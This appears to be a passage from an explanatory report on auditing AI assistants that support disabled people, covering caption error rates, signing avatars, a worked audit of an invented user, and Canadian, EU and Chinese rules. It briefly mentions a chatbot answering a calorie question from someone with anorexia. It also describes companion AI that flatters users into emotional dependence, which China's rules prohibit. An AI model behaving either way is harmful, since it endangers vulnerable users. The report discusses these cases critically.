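The chatbots of 2026 are far more capable than Tessa, and many would take care in answering a question about calories from someone with anorexia. That is a reason to run a new trial comparing them with a human helpline, but it doesn't make the old trial any more relevant.

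### Captions and signing avatars

Deaf people use several kinds of human support at work. Speech-to-text reporters type live captions. Sign language interpreters translate speech into signs for the deaf person and signs into speech for hearing colleagues. Automatic captions could in principle replace the reporter, but they do only half of the interpreter's job because they don't turn signs into speech.

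The usual measure of caption accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

A one-hour meeting at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, so even a 5% error rate means 450 errors. The rate counts a missing "the" the same as "I can't do Friday" transcribed as "I can do Friday", though only the second error could leave the speaker with a deadline they said they couldn't meet.

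Recording conditions affect the accuracy of speech recognition as much as the software does. Radford, Kim and colleagues, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), tested OpenAI's Whisper on many kinds of recording. Its error rate was 2.7% on clearly read audiobooks, 16.9% on meetings where each speaker wore a microphone, and 36.4% on meetings recorded by a distant microphone. Those figures are four years old and too pessimistic for current systems, but a supplier who quotes a single accuracy figure should have to say which kind of recording it came from.

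The survey by RNID and DeafATW shows how errors can harm users, though it didn't measure error rates. One deaf manager took a training course with speech-to-text software on a laptop in place of her interpreter. The trainer stood too far from the microphone and didn't understand why he needed it. She only just passed, while a colleague she managed scored 100% and was promoted over her. Another woman reads an AI notetaker's captions in meetings, but she misses part of the conversation and zones out.

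Of the 231 people in the survey who had an award, 20% said its limits meant they had to rely more on automatic or AI subtitles. The two organisations recruited respondents through their own mailing lists and social media. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so the share across the scheme could be lower.

They argue that human interpreters "cannot be substituted with technology or other solutions". They say captions struggle with accents, specialist vocabulary and several people sharing a microphone, and lose tone and humour. Better software could fix much of that, but the captions would still be in written English, which for many people who sign is a second language. A perfect transcript may suit a man who lost his hearing at 50 and be of little use to a woman who grew up signing. An auditor should test these groups separately, because an average across "deaf users"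 would misrepresent both.

Interpreters also do work that accuracy scores don't measure. Among signers who wanted to work regularly with the same interpreters, 99% said it was because the interpreters come to understand their job and its jargon, and 81% wanted someone alert to cultural misunderstandings. Some respondents rely on interpreters or other communication support workers to check their written English.

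Signing avatars, animated figures that translate speech or text into sign language, avoid the problem of written English. In a 2018 statement, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters accepted them for fixed messages prepared in advance, such as railway station announcements, but warned against using them for live conversation. A station announcement is the same every time, so deaf people can check the translation before anyone relies on it. In a live conversation, the person who needs the translation cannot tell when it is wrong.

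AI translation has changed a great deal since 2018. RNID is not against it, but holds that it is not yet a viable alternative to an interpreter. In 2026, with government funding, RNID began a public dialogue about the technology's future with people who use British Sign Language. A fair trial would have deaf employees attend real meetings, some with an interpreter and some with the AI, then ask them what their colleagues decided and count how often they joined in. The count matters because an avatar could translate every sentence but too late for its user to interrupt.

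### Reasons to want a replacement

Much of the evidence so far comes from people who lost a human service or feared losing one. There are also good reasons to want a machine, most obviously cost. If an assistant cost £500 a year, the price of one average support worker would buy it for 21 people. Most of the disabled people who might qualify for Access to Work get nothing from it, and a small improvement for many of them could outweigh a loss for one person. A non-inferiority test can't show whether that trade is worth making, because it measures only whether the people who had the old service are worse off. A government may decide to accept their loss for the sake of others, but it should then say so rather than tell Mara that the assistant does the same job.

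Human services are also less available in practice than on paper. In the deaf organisations' survey, 13% of people who had received a decision had waited more than ten months for it. One woman had contacted over 70 interpreters, and the rate she could offer would not cover their travel costs. People in that position have no human service for AI captions to replace, so the captions only need to be better than no help at all. The danger is that an emergency measure becomes permanent, and the next case manager sees someone who is "already managing" with captions.

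A machine is also available at night, and some people prefer it to a person. Several users of the reminder robot liked it better than being reminded by staff, and one of the women in Cali said a device would make her feel more autonomous than help from a person. Privacy can be another reason to prefer a machine. Mara's support worker reads her email, and Mara may prefer that software read it, although the company that runs the software would then have access to it too.

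These preferences deserve the same weight as a wish to keep a human, as long as the person has tried both and can change their mind. A person may also prefer the AI for some tasks and a human for others. In the invented trial, the AI passed the tests for email and running the week but failed the one for meetings. If Mara's own results were similar, she might hand email and running the week over to the AI and keep her support worker for meetings. They could then use the hour they now spend replanning her days to practise what she wants to say on Tuesday.

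## Combining the measurements in one audit

Mara's employer has to decide whether to renew the assistant, ask for changes to it, or stop paying for her support worker. No single measurement is enough to decide this. Her goal scores show a loss in meetings but not what caused it. Her email skills have eroded, according to her unaided results, but those results don't show whether she minds. Some results are also hard to interpret without an earlier measurement to compare them with, so the order of the measurements matters.

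### The order of work

1. Say who the users are, counting everyone to whom the deployer will offer the AI, and whether the audit will test it as an addition to human support or as a replacement for it.
2. Ask people about their goals before they get the AI, and keep their first answers word for word.
3. Take baselines over several weeks. These cover progress on each goal, performance on the tasks that the AI will help with, and who helps with them now.
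4. Write down the thresholds for success, redesign and stopping.
5. Introduce features one at a time, score the goals every week, and test reliance and unaided performance on fixed dates.
6. After three months, fill in the gap table with the person and anyone who helps them.
7. Decide what to do about each goal.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 after six months and then every year, or sooner if the model, the person's health or their other support changes.

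The first four steps have to happen before Mara starts using the AI. Her thresholds might be reaching the expected level on every goal within three months, losing no more than 10 points in any skill she wants to keep, and stopping immediately after two missed medical appointments.

Mara can set the thresholds for her own goals, but she may not know which failures are most dangerous for people with similar injuries. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary national standard, requires organisations to work with national disability organisations and other experts to set thresholds for unacceptable harm.

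A charity with 30 users and one part-time evaluator can't take all of these measurements. It could leave out the offloading score and the dependence questionnaire, which it can add later. It should keep the goal interviews and the unaided tests, because they provide a baseline that it can't collect afterwards.

### What the developer and the deployer can see

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes judging people and AI together by the traces of what they did. Its measures cover what happened, how people used the AI, what went wrong, and what changed over time. The "changed-to-wrong" measure counts how often someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice.

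Mara did this 12 times in 200 emails. Her assistant's ordinary logs would not have shown it, because the software doesn't normally ask for her answer first, and only her manager knew which emails were urgent. The developer would have to build a test mode that asks for her answer first, and the deployer would have to supply the right answers.

| | Developer | Deployer or service |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | Requests, edits and reversals; results of model tests; error rates across many users | What happened after Mara sent the email; her meetings; her deadlines; who else helps her; who stopped using the AI |
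| Must share | Dates of updates and outages; known errors; test results for relevant groups; each user's own logs, if the user agrees | Errors that people found; goals the AI does not serve; changes in workload or human support |

If the developer changes the model in week 8 without telling anyone, the auditor may credit the calendar feature for an improvement that came from the update. The deployer can cause the same error by doubling the support worker's hours partway through the audit.

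Neither the developer nor Mara's employer needs all the information the other has. The developer has to know that the assistant's meeting notes contain wrong dates, but not that Mara has a brain injury. Her employer has to know how often the notes are wrong and doesn't need to see what she typed to the assistant on a bad morning.

### Deciding what to do about each goal

The auditor can now compare progress on each goal with what the person has lost or handed over:

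| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Progress without erosion | Keep the AI and secure a backup |
| Progress with erosion | Ask whether the lost skill matters to the user, and redesign the AI if it does |
| No progress, high reliance | Act on this first: arrange other help, then change or withdraw the feature |
| No progress, low reliance | Find out whether the tool or its uptake failed |

"Progress" here means reaching the level the person and the auditor expected. For someone with an illness that worsens over time, that might mean staying at the same level for a year.

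High reliance without progress is the most urgent result because the person may have given up another way of reaching the goal for one that isn't working. They may not complain, especially if the AI makes each day feel easier. But switching it off suddenly could leave them with no help at all, so other help has to be in place first.

When people barely use the AI, poor results don't show that it is useless. Perhaps nobody taught them how to use it, or it doesn't work with their screen reader. The deployer could fix those problems and measure again after a few weeks. If people then use the AI regularly and still make no progress, the AI itself is more likely to be the cause.

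Mara's results after six months fall into three different rows:

| Goal | Before the assistant | With it | Without it again | Row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails answered on time | 60% | 85% | 47% | Progress with erosion |
| Days out of ten that she plans herself | 3 | 5 | 3 | Progress without erosion |
| Meetings out of ten in which she uses her own words | 4 | 2 | Not yet tested | No progress, high reliance |

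The middle row comes from two weeks in which she managed without the assistant's calendar but kept her medical reminders and her usual support. The written finding might read:

> The assistant has helped Mara with two of her three goals and has probably set her back on the third. She answers 85% of her email on time, up from 60%, but only 47% when she works without the assistant. She accepts that loss but not the wrong dates in her replies, so the supplier should show the source of each date beside the draft. A colleague will cover urgent email during outages. She plans five days in ten, up from three. The employer should keep the calendar and print a copy every Monday in case it fails. She speaks in her own words in two meetings out of ten, down from four, and reads a script in the other eight. From Monday, the assistant will offer her a few prompts first and write a script only if she still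 wants one. The chair will pause after each question, and the auditor will count again after 20 meetings. The audit did not test whether the assistant could replace Mara's support worker, who still corrects dates and helps replan her week, so it gives no grounds for ending that support. Mara has read this finding and will keep the setting that gives her scripts without prompts after a bad night.

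A fall from four meetings in ten to two in ten could easily be chance. The auditor acts on it anyway because it began after the scripts arrived, Mara recognises it, and offering prompts first has almost no downside. The prompts and the pauses start together, so the auditor won't learn which of them worked, but Mara cares more about speaking than about finding that out.

### When the results disagree

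Suppose Mara also gives the assistant top marks for satisfaction. Averaging those marks with her goal scores would produce a number that describes neither. The auditor should report both and look for the reason:

- She may not know about the failures. The auditor can show her some of the wrong dates and ask again.
- She may like the assistant for something that isn't on her list, such as dreading Tuesdays less. That could be a fourth goal, with its own scale.
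- The target may have been unrealistic. Her progress before the assistant arrived, or that of similar people without one, gives some idea.
- She may be afraid of losing the assistant if she criticises it, in which case someone from outside the company should ask.

People's reported trust can also disagree with their behaviour. The auditor should use behaviour to judge what someone does and an unaided test to judge what they can do alone, but should still take Mara's word for what she values.

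### How many people, and which ones

For a deployer with many users, a simple formula shows how precise a percentage will be. If a share p of n randomly chosen users reach their main goal, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If about half of users succeed, a sample of 96 gives a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and narrowing it to 5 points takes 385 users. Rare harms are harder to rule out. If none of 60 users misses a vital medicine, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, since the upper limit after zero cases in n people is roughly 3/n.

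Small groups are the biggest difficulty. In a group of ten people whose goal scores have a standard deviation of 10, the average is uncertain by about 7 points either way, which is more than half a level for someone with a single goal. The Canadian standard requires separate results for disabled people. It also warns that many disabled people will remain statistical outliers even when the data represent them proportionally, so blind users and people with memory difficulties each need their own results.

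If a group is too small for statistical analysis, the auditor can interview everyone in it. The standard also says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, a lack of "quantifiable certainty" is no reason to delay protecting people. For example, a deployer that hears of two dangerous medicine errors among ten blind users should act without waiting for a confidence interval.

### Consent, independence and the design of the audit

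Mara's employer pays her salary, so someone independent should ask her to take part and promise that she will keep the assistant and her support worker if she says no. Under the Canadian standard, disabled people can withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time without negative consequences.

Anonymity won't protect her, because she is the only user in the office and everyone would know the finding is about her. Her employer should therefore see the finding only after she has read it, and should never see the diaries, screenshots or questionnaire answers behind it. Colleagues who appear in recordings of meetings must also agree.

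Accessibility Standards Canada requires neutral experts to check that an AI system meets accessibility and equity criteria before an organisation decides to buy it. It defines them as people with no "financial, personal, or professional stakes in the outcome". Almost nobody around Mara meets that definition. The supplier wants a renewal, the employer might like to save money, and the support worker could lose her job. Each knows things the auditor needs to hear, but none of them should score Mara's goals.

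A check before purchase can't show what six months of use will do to someone's skills, so the auditor has to come back. The contract should fix the fee in advance and let the auditor publish an unwelcome result, but the auditor should need Mara's agreement to publish anything that identifies her.

Disabled people should also help design the audit. The Canadian standard requires organisations to pay disabled people, or their organisations, to test a system's accessibility before use, and to involve them in assessing its impact. They can also find faults in the audit itself. For example, deaf people who sign would probably notice that a test of captions assumes fluent written English. A disability organisation can't say what Mara wants from her week, so the auditor needs her interview as well as the organisation's advice.

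### When a measure becomes a target

If a council pays its supplier a bonus when users' goal scores are high, the supplier's trainers, who help users write their goals, have a reason to suggest easy ones. A bonus for low offloading scores would reward the supplier for an assistant that makes a blind man do unnecessary work to have his post read aloud.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it in one direction. A deployer can reduce this problem by having outsiders write and score the goals, and by using pairs of measures that are hard to improve together by cheating. For example, an assistant that discourages people from accepting any advice will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

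The auditor can also keep some test emails and conversations secret from the developer, and replace them once the developer has seen them. Unaided tests are harder to manipulate than questionnaires, but a deployer could still coach people for them. Occasional interviews about what has changed in people's lives may reveal a problem that nobody thought to score.

### What law and standards now require

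Canada's standard, the EU's AI Act and China's rules on human-like AI each cover part of this audit, but none requires anyone to ask individual users what they want and then measure whether they get it.

The Canadian standard, from December 2025, is the most useful on gaps and replacement. An organisation that follows it must offer disabled people an alternative to AI that is equally available and reasonable in timeliness, cost and convenience. Deaf people, for instance, must be able to ask for a human interpreter without penalty. If AI takes over decisions that people used to make, the organisation must keep staff with the expertise to make them. It must also monitor real-world effects, keep a public register of harms, and halt a system that no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria.

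The standard lists "erosion of agency and autonomy" among the harms to assess, but gives no way to measure it and no test for reliance or lost skill. Involving disabled people in decisions about a system also falls short of recording each person's goals. The standard is voluntary, so an organisation can ignore it unless a law or contract makes it binding.

The EU's AI Act is binding and mentions over-reliance by name. Providers, the Act's term for developers, must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. *Automation bias in the AI Act* explains that providers must also enable those people to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI output. The paper argues that this focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, including the context in which people work. Mara's employer, for example,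 sets the deadlines that leave her no time to check a draft.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties:

- They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as AI that helps decide who gets essential public benefits.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are, or are part of, certain regulated products.
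- Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

An ordinary email assistant is not high-risk, so Article 14 will probably never apply to Mara's. It would apply to a system that advised an official on whether Mara should get a public grant for her support worker, but even then it would cover the official's over-reliance, not Mara's.

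Another duty does cover Mara, because employers that deploy AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy whether or not the system is high-risk. Her employer could meet that duty with a training course, without checking whether she catches more errors afterwards.

The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent auditors for the systems it supervises. The law firm Steptoe notes that providers of high-risk systems must still monitor them after sale, and that Commission guidance and a template are due by 2 September 2027. The template could include questions about reliance and lost skills, but the Act doesn't require them.

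China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, deal with dependence most directly. They apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the rules in full into Japanese. Providers may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, or aim for the service to replace social contact. When providers notice signs of excessive dependence, they must remind the user that the replies come from AI.

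They must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), lists this reminder under measures for dependent users, but the full text of the rules applies it to everyone. Time is easy to count but is a poor measure of dependence, because a lonely man might talk to a companion for only 20 minutes a day and speak to nobody else. A provider could also show every required pop-up to users who dismiss them unread.

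Providers have to assess safety before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect a provider that has skipped its assessment. But providers carry out the assessments themselves, and they don't have to test what users can do without the service.

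The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so they wouldn't cover Mara's assistant. They give special protection to children and older people but not to disabled adults. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the use of a single criterion for vulnerability and proposes also considering users' mental condition.

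Shortly before the rules took effect, Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao would remove its tool for customising personas, and that Alibaba's Qwen had issued a similar alert. Users attached to a persona they had made could lose it suddenly, whereas an auditor would plan such a removal carefully. The rules require providers to announce the end of a service in advance if they can, but not to find out how its users manage afterwards.

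| Audit question | Canada's standard | EU AI Act | China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which goals does the user value? | Involves disabled people in decisions, but records no individual goals | Not covered | Not covered |
| Is the user making progress? | Monitors real-world effects, but not progress on personal goals | Not covered | Not covered |
| Is reliance appropriate, and what happens without the AI? | Names erosion of autonomy as a harm, but sets no measure | Awareness of over-reliance among those who oversee high-risk systems | Emotional dependence and time spent, but no unaided test |
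| What remains unmet, and who meets it? | Human alternatives and a register of harms | Human oversight, but no replacement for lost support | Emergency contacts and notice of closure, but no continuing support |
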